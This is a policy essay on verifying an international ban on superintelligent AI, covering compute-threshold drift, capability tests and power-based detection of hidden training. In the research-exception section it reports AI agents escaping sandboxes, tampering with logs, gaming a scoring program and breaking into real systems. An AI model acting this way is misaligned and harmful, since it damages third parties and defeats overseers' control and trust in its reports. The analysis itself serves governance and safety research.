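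The next round of the dialogue was due in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. They made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's report of the summit does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

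Other governments want more. On 26 September Balakrishnan asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, like the one on climate change. He called for clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and suggested AI may need an international body to set technical standards, citing the IAEA as one example. But he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. The same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding government oversight of frontier models.

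| Step | Tier | Ban | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | none | none | none; the two sides compare testing methods |
| US-China incident channel | none | none | none; each side reports its own incidents |
| US-China understanding on military AI | applies to "major" operations, a term nobody has defined | on launching them without human involvement | none announced |
| Finnish-Norwegian declaration | none specified | none specified | calls for binding oversight, but is only a declaration |
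| Singapore's proposed convention | none specified | "clear limits" on autonomous systems, still undefined | testing before deployment; no inspectors specified |

The understanding on military AI comes closest to a ban, but it restricts a use of AI and would not stop anyone from building a more powerful system. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation.

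The tiers now in force are in American export policy, which lets China buy the H200 under licence but nothing more powerful. Washington imposed that limit alone and does not offer to lift it in return for safer AI. The United States eased controls on the H200 earlier in 2026 as part of a wider easing of tensions in which China suspended its export controls on rare earths, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks on the incident channel left out chip controls. As long as chip controls are excluded, American negotiators cannot offer China better chips in exchange for restraint.

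## Whether AI can be measured and kept small as chemicals and uranium can

The Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards both rely on quantities, and the danger posed by a given quantity hardly changes over time. A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1950, and 8 kilograms of plutonium is still roughly enough for a bomb. An AI agreement would need an equally stable measure, but the usual candidate, training compute, becomes an unreliable measure of danger within a few years. A model also differs from a chemical in that nobody can test it before making it, anyone who holds it can copy it, and it can do research.

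### How fast the threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through better algorithms and better data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take the following amount after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given ability. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now, the draft's ban threshold, would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years (10^24 / 27). After about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the draft requires no report below that level. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at the same rate, 8 kilograms would have become 0.14 grams after ten years.

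The limit on undeclared chips has the same problem. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which still uses that rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about the same figure from the falling cost of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

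Newer estimates that try to include post-training are higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of about a tenfold fall a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. His estimate appeared in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025. It found a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results, and forecast about 20-fold for the following year.

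| Estimate | Yearly fall | What a 10^24 ability takes after three years | Time until it takes less than 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of language models | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10^22 | 4.7 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^21 | 2 years |
| MIRI, forecast for one year | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, highest result for 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

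The fastest rates are very unlikely to last. The bottom row implies that a single H100 could match a near-frontier model of 2025 after a few hours of training. MIRI's method also draws lines through the few models that reached each score with the least compute, and Ho notes that such lines have sometimes implied absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. It seems most reasonable to assume that the compute needed falls three- to tenfold a year, in which case the draft's original thresholds would last two to four years. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the ban line. A developer could match Grok 4 with a training run below the line after 5.7 years at the slower of these rates and 2.7 years at the faster.

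The best reply is that much of this progress depends on compute continuing to grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. By Ho's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Two changes of this kind, which help more in larger runs, may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that if compute stopped growing, abilities would eventually stagnate. A cap on training compute would then slow the algorithmic progress that threatens to undermine the cap.

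A cap would also cut off one source of models that take little compute to train. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a shortcut called distillation. In one early case this preserved 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. If a cap prevented anyone from training a superintelligence, developers could not distil one into a smaller model.

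These are good reasons to expect slower drift under a ban, but they give little support for expecting no drift at all. The comparison of designs extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. Ho also observes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Researchers limited to small runs would work on improving them, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that academic laboratories already do this. The draft's restrictions on research are therefore essential to its compute limits, and even with them the council would probably have to lower the limits repeatedly, bringing more ordinary work under inspection each time.

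Regulators who supervise frontier AI without banning it face the opposite pressure, to raise the compute threshold as more models cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Belfield's rising threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it could not also mark a fixed level of danger, because the models that drop out of supervision are no less dangerous than before and newer ones trained with the same compute are more capable.

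### Sorting models by what they can do

A chemist can test a milligram of a new compound and learn how poisonous a tonne would be, and nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment from a speck of dust. A small AI model is a much less reliable guide to a large one, because some of the large one's abilities may become clear only once it exists. *The Closing Window* argues that nobody knows what abilities a system will have until it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might therefore find out where the danger begins only after they have passed that point.

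Training compute is a reasonable guide to capability among models of the same generation. Epoch AI tested this by estimating several models' training compute from their benchmark scores. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, which is accurate enough to tell a 10^22 FLOP model from a 10^24 FLOP one. But compute is a poor guide across generations. For example, the open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does substantially better on an exam covering dozens of subjects.

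Testing models' abilities directly would avoid this problem. A limit on what a model can do would not become outdated as algorithms improved. It would exempt a large model that only reads X-rays but cover a small one that was unexpectedly good at designing weapons.

The main difficulty is that developers can test a model only after building it, and by then they may have already created what the treaty was meant to prevent. A government could let inspectors watch it destroy a shell of nerve agent, but it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

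Tests can also give a misleading picture of a model. Anthropic's checks before release did not warn of the misconduct that its models later showed in cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. That failure concerned the models' inclinations, which are harder to test than their abilities, but a regulator would need to know both. Developers can also train a model to score well on particular benchmarks without improving it much at real work, and a treaty that banned high scores would give them a reason to aim for low scores instead.

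Most people who defend compute thresholds accept that they are crude. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes them as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. In a tiered ban, this review could begin during training. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body request copies of a model at any stage, so the body could test each copy and stop the run if a score approached a limit.

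A worrying result from a capability test during training would be a good reason to stop a run, even one under the compute limit. A reassuring result should not allow a run to exceed the limit, because the model is still unfinished. This rule would block some large models that are in fact harmless, unless negotiators wrote exceptions for them. The CWC also combines a simple rule for where inspectors go with a broader rule for what is illegal, but its broader rule can rely on chemists to determine what a substance does.

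### Whether a research exception can stay small

Some people would want a ban on superintelligence to include an exception like the CWC's one-tonne allowance, so that a few laboratories could study dangerous models and learn how to control them. Such an exception would be harder to keep small than the CWC's, because a researcher can copy a model, while a chemist has to make each additional gram of sarin.

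According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions, so a laboratory has many copies before the model is finished. The paper calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and notes that a developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. A treaty could limit how many laboratories may hold a dangerous model, but it could not usefully limit how much of it they hold.

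A model can also act outside the laboratory that is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

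OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

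Running AI agents in separate sandboxes is the closest equivalent to keeping quantities of chemicals or uranium small, because it should limit each agent to what it can do alone. But the message board combined hundreds of small experiments into one large one.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during seven test runs. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company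 but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which it discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A state would have to misuse its Schedule 1 facility on purpose, but Anthropic did not know for seven months that one of its experiments had led to an attack on someone.

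Anthropic argues in its defence that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models kept to their assigned tasks, never tried to hide what they had done, and did not coordinate with other agents. They were also running without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. One research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. On this view, the incidents justify repairing the test environments, much as a laboratory would repair a leaking fume cupboard without closing down.

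The defence is partly convincing. Isolating a computer from the internet is not difficult, and none of these accounts describes a model copying its own weights to the outside. But OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and an AI agent, unlike sarin, can search for gaps in its containment. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

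Government supervision would not remove the problem either. A body like the UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice to run a research exception. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions there.

European law shows how hard such an exception is to write. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The counterargument is that a test that breaks into real companies has taken place in the real world. But the Act defines real-world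 testing as something a developer sets out to do, so a simulation that reached the internet by accident fits neither category well. The European Commission may soon have to take a position, as Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Negotiators of an AI ban could avoid that argument by making the exception depend on what a model can reach, not on what its developers intend. A laboratory would lose its permission if a model under study had any route to an outside network. This rule would prevent some useful experiments, such as observing a model on the real internet. But it would be closer to the CWC's limits on reaction vessels, which an inspector can check without judging anyone's motives.

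### Research by models that already exist

The MIRI draft lets people keep running old models because, in August 2025, those models seemed unable to do much to advance superintelligence. If that is no longer true, a country could obey every limit on training while using its existing models to look for ways around those limits. Current laws have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds, including the one in the EU's AI Act, and found that all base duties on training and none on inference. It also cites four ways to get frontier abilities without crossing a training threshold: adapting a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a model more computing time to answer.

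There are many old models to choose from. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Around the same time, Epoch AI had identified 33 above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. After another year and a half of releases, probably well over 100 models exceed the draft's ban line.

Many of these have open weights, which anyone can download. Open weights were still rare at this scale in June 2024. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) found 84 large open models, but most were between 10^23 and 10^24. By early 2025, three of the 16 largest models in *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's data, had open weights: Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are also over the line. So are Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B, according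 to *ÜberWeb* (2026). The full number must be considerably larger than these seven.

The ban line is a poor guide to a model's size. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion weights and runs on a good gaming computer, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Much larger models would also escape inspection under the draft, which lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared. At 80 gigabytes each, these chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold one of the largest open models. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at a tenth of their top speed, they could produce about a million 1,000-token answers a day.

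It is harder to measure whether those answers could advance AI research, but evidence from 2026 suggests they could. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 study of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which Codex contributors completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. The study covers only one project, and its results are more about writing code than having ideas. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further, dividing up a technical problem and working on it for days without human direction. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. The group expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or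 companies deliberately slow development.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months for hacking in October. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. So if a closed model can do useful AI research today, an open one will probably be able to within a year.

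The best argument that this matters less than it seems is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm, and that their benefits did not appear at small scale. Another Epoch AI report argues that even millions of automated researchers would be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. Under the draft, testing a new training method above 10^22 FLOP would require permission. Old models could propose thousands of methods, but their owners could test them only in small runs.

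This would probably prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence from inference alone. It would do much less to protect the thresholds themselves, because small runs are enough to test methods that make small runs more effective, and those methods would weaken the thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that automated research could speed up algorithmic progress, which is already rapid. Some improvements, such as better ways to organise a team of agents, need no training run at all.

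The draft's assumption about old models was reasonable for August 2025, but negotiators should not rely on it now. An agreement signed in 2027 would need rules on inference from the first day, at least in large data centres, which can run the most copies of a model at once. If small clusters could run a model able to automate AI research, they would need monitoring too, which *The Closing Window* says might prove prohibitively difficult. The draft's 16-chip allowance would then be one of the first provisions removed.

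## Whether inspectors could check permitted AI work

A tiered ban on AI would leave most chips running, so inspectors would have to tell permitted computing from banned computing on the same machines. Experiments in 2026 suggest inspectors could often recognise training by its electricity use, at least on chips they know about. Finding chips a government had hidden would be much harder.

### What an inspector would see

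Inspectors could not tell from looking at a data centre's equipment whether its chips were training a banned model or doing permitted work such as translation or weather forecasting. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have physical materials to check. At a dye works, they can follow a chemical from its storage tank to the reaction vessels and take a sample if something looks wrong. In an enrichment hall, they can weigh cylinders of uranium and wipe surfaces for particles.

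| | Chemical plant | Enrichment hall | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | tonnes of a chemical | kilograms of uranium | chips, and the electricity they use |
| What gives banned work away | an unexpected chemical in a sample | particles above the declared enrichment | patterns in power use or network traffic, or the computation itself |
| What remains afterwards | residues in pipes and soil | particles on surfaces | files and logs, which the owner controls |
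| Time to switch to banned work | usually days or more, to clean and refit vessels | hours to weeks | seconds |

Chips are easier to count than chemicals because they are solid objects that can carry serial numbers. An inspector can count them as exactly as sealed reactor fuel, without the measurement errors that occur at a reprocessing plant.

### Finding the building

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), analysts can reliably find a data centre from outside only if it uses at least about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts spot data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the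 sample but missed all four smaller ones.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside | Findable if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | very large cooling plant | yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on a hospital | much less likely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | no |

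Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out that an owner has hidden a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The amount of computing that satellites could miss is also likely to grow. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues and satellites still miss everything below 10 megawatts, a site just under that limit could hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in three years. Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs.

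The biggest sites are easy to watch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used satellite images, permits and other public sources to track 13 large American data centres, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025. The record for the most powerful single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the most advanced training is moving into buildings that are easy to spot. But a government that wanted to cheat would have little reason to use a well-known site. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide a great deal of computing power, as Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

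### Following the chips

A register of chips, like the one in the MIRI draft, would help inspectors find sites that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

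New chips would be easier to register than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those few factories could record each chip before it left. They would still have to find millions of chips already sold, and the register would not show what any chip was being used for.

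Cameras would help to keep the register accurate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centres already use security cameras, which could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. They also suggest checking that a new data centre has no hidden rooms. Nuclear inspectors have long relied on cameras, but cameras cannot show what the chips are computing.

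### Telling one computation from another

*If you can't trust then verify* (2026) recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors did not need to know what happened inside, because a banned missile had to leave through the gate and could not be smaller than a certain size. Computing has no equivalent checkpoint, because the owner of a data centre can use a banned model without moving it. A permitted training run also uses the same arithmetic as a banned one, only less of it.

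Training does leave a rhythm in the electricity supply. In a large run, the chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Inference is more irregular because users' requests keep changing the work. Four studies in 2026 tested whether an outsider could use such differences:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report about themselves, such as power and temperature.
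- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put the same kind of probe on one H200, but compared its readings with earlier recordings of the work that the owner had declared. His method flags anything that looks different and needs no examples of cheating.
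- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Result without disguise | Result with disguised training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case | the owner's software reports the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case; at least 98% with an extra rule | one chip |
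| Kimpson | at least 99.9% of training detected | at least 99.9% detected | one chip; needs honest recordings of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | at least 96% of training detected | at least 87% of runs detected within a day | simulation only |

These are good results for a field that had hardly any such tests a year earlier. Kimpson detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, which would be fast enough even for a site that could cross the ban threshold in three hours. In small-scale training, the most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues found required two to nearly four times as much computing to reach the same result.

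False alarms could still overwhelm the inspectors. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Because a large run uses thousands of chips at once, inspectors could respond only to alarms that many chips raise together. Kimpson's experiment used one chip, so it cannot show how well this would work.

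A meter for the whole building looks more practical. In a simulation, Kimpson and colleagues kept false alarms to 0.1 per cent over a day of observation. If inspectors watched 500 sites and judged each one daily, they would have to investigate about 180 false alarms a year, roughly as many as the visits the OPCW makes to industrial sites. But other work with a similar rhythm of power use also sets off the detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned in April that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. Kimpson and colleagues provide a rate, but it was not measured in a real building.

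### Measuring how much computing took place

To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors must also know how much computing took place, which power readings show much less reliably. The energy used by one operation depends on the numbers involved and how the chip handles them, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips in which, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because chips work faster in some number formats than in others. A more realistic calculation still could not rule out hidden work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity.

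The gap shrinks if inspectors can rerun some of the declared work. For a training run, they would take a saved copy of the unfinished model, repeat the next few steps with the declared code and data, and check that they got the same result. They could then tell whether the declared work was real and how much energy it should have used. With reruns and other restrictions on the owner, the undetectable share fell to 5.9 per cent.

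Even 5.9 per cent is a lot of computing in a large data centre. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s at their top 8-bit speed, the hidden work could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the estimate of how much computing took place with a detector that recognises training. Rerunning also can't check work that the owner never declared, and it requires access to a company's code and data.

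Network taps could show whether thousands of chips were exchanging data as they do in a large training run. This might help where power readings are ambiguous, but none of the four detection studies tested network taps. Kimpson and colleagues also object that, unlike a power meter outside the building, a tap on the links between chips depends on equipment the owner controls.

Monitoring built into the chips would be more precise than any of these methods, because a chip could keep a signed record of its own work. But the tamper-resistant version that inspectors would need does not yet exist, according to Kimpson and colleagues. Chips already in use would probably need outside monitoring for years.

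Inspectors would also learn little from these checks about what people use a permitted model for. The same chips can run the same model to answer medical questions or to design a better training method, and only the text differs. Power readings can distinguish training from inference, but nobody has shown that they can distinguish one conversation from another. If negotiators decided to restrict AI research done by old models, inspectors would need some way to examine the requests.

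### The trouble with secrets

Monitoring that reassures a rival can also give it useful intelligence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) presents this as the first of three warnings from arms control, drawing on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why agreements are so rare. Its test case is a promise by the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Each government would need enough access to believe the other's declarations, but that access might also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a crisis.

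Daley argues that the difficulties make one another worse. Giving inspectors more access exposes more secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI helps inspectors spot cheating, but it also helps them work out things they were never meant to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

The power experiments support his concern. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have mostly studied such physical signals as a way to steal information, and have used them to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. A probe that convinces an inspector that a company is not training a model might therefore also let a competitor learn how the company's models work. Managed access helps a chemical plant because staff can cover a secret machine, but in a data centre the signal that inspectors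 need may also reveal the company's secrets.

Lawfare, an American website on national security law, describes cryptographic techniques that would let a company run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. An inspector would see only that a training run had stayed below the limit. This would be better than letting inspectors see the data and trusting them to keep it confidential. The techniques would work only for questions that negotiators could turn into an exact calculation, and the question of whether a project counts as AI research cannot yet be defined that precisely.

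Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. Governments would probably also resist inspection of the computers that support those weapons. A power meter at the fence would be less intrusive than a visit, but its readings might reveal when an army was busy. Exempting military sites entirely would leave the same kind of gap as the exception for submarine fuel in nuclear safeguards.

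### What nuclear inspectors have managed

States have accepted very intrusive inspection before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the checks on peaceful nuclear programmes, on American and Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests. In all three areas, it finds no known major failure by the strongest system in wide use, and every known attempt at a serious violation under those systems was discovered. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. They concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones.

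The inspection record is encouraging, though it leaves out any violations that nobody has discovered. Even good inspection methods do not help once a government refuses access. The strongest system for nuclear material includes the Additional Protocol, for example, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Baker concludes that preparation could reduce the problems of inspecting AI chips to ones that nuclear inspectors have handled before. He calls for affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and for an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand when they had the political will. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. But his argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips, and some of the danger may now come from smaller clusters and from existing models.

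Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, also think AI specialists can learn from this history. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of checking that AI proposals often confuse. The IAEA inspects a country to check whether its civilian programme is really civilian, whereas arms control treaties let rival states check each other's compliance. The MIRI draft, with its American and Chinese inspectors, is closer to the second kind.

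The newsletter argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. It advises governments not to plan around the worst case, to define terms carefully, and to start the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. Daley's history supports the point about politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

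The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, proposes that Australia build expertise in inspecting AI work. It argues that Australia has no leading AI companies to favour and so no use for a rival's secrets. Australia already runs 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty and has an office that handles nuclear and chemical inspections. *AI needs trust* concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral, so Australia would be better suited to being one member of a larger body than to acting as a referee.

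Countries outside the leading group have reason to want a role in inspections. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) compared 128 arms control agreements and found that those giving monitors more power also placed a heavier burden on the monitored parties, but did not increase those parties' power to contest the findings as much. An inspectorate staffed only by the strongest states would probably repeat that pattern.

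### Which checks look feasible

The optimists' case is strong for large, declared data centres. Few companies make the chips, the buildings are conspicuous, and several independent checks could cover one another's gaps. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing and releasing frontier AI. According to Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support work on verification. Amodo makes verification equipment and hosted the chips in two of the power experiments, so it has an interest in whether verification is judged feasible. It is also easier for developers to ask for better tools than to admit inspectors. Still, the chemical industry's early support helped make the CWC workable.

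With today's methods, inspectors could probably enforce a rule against enormous training runs in known buildings, but they could not yet enforce a ban whose limits had fallen to a few hundred chips. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach the ban threshold in 12 days and might never show up on a satellite image. Resolving an accusation against a military data centre could take weeks, and by then the chips might be doing something harmless.

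### Tests that would decide it

The most useful next experiment would be in a working data centre. The Lowy Institute suggests that Australia, which has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, support voluntary trials in some of them. Over several months, an independent team could run undeclared training at times kept secret from inspectors, who would watch only the power meters. If the inspectors caught nearly every run and had few enough false alarms to investigate, the trial would answer the strongest objection to the power studies. If ordinary scientific computing set off the alarm every day, inspectors would have to rely on more intrusive methods.

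Governments would need a separate trial to test how well analysts can find hidden sites. They could choose a region containing data centres of 500 to 20,000 chips and ask analysts to find them using satellite images, electricity records and sales documents, without telling them how many there were. The present 10-megawatt estimate rests on a single study, and the trial would produce a better-supported one to replace it. Negotiators could also use the results to judge how low a threshold they could enforce.

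A third team should try to recover as many commercial and military secrets as it can from the readings that a treaty would give inspectors. Unlike Britain's trials of managed access, this trial should include both cheating and compliant hosts, so that it measures both how well secrets are protected and how well cheating is detected.

The rules on old models would be the hardest to test. In the test, inspectors would receive records from a data centre that ran only permitted models and try to identify the jobs that amounted to AI research. If they could do this only by reading everyone's requests, governments would have to either accept that surveillance or leave most inference unchecked.
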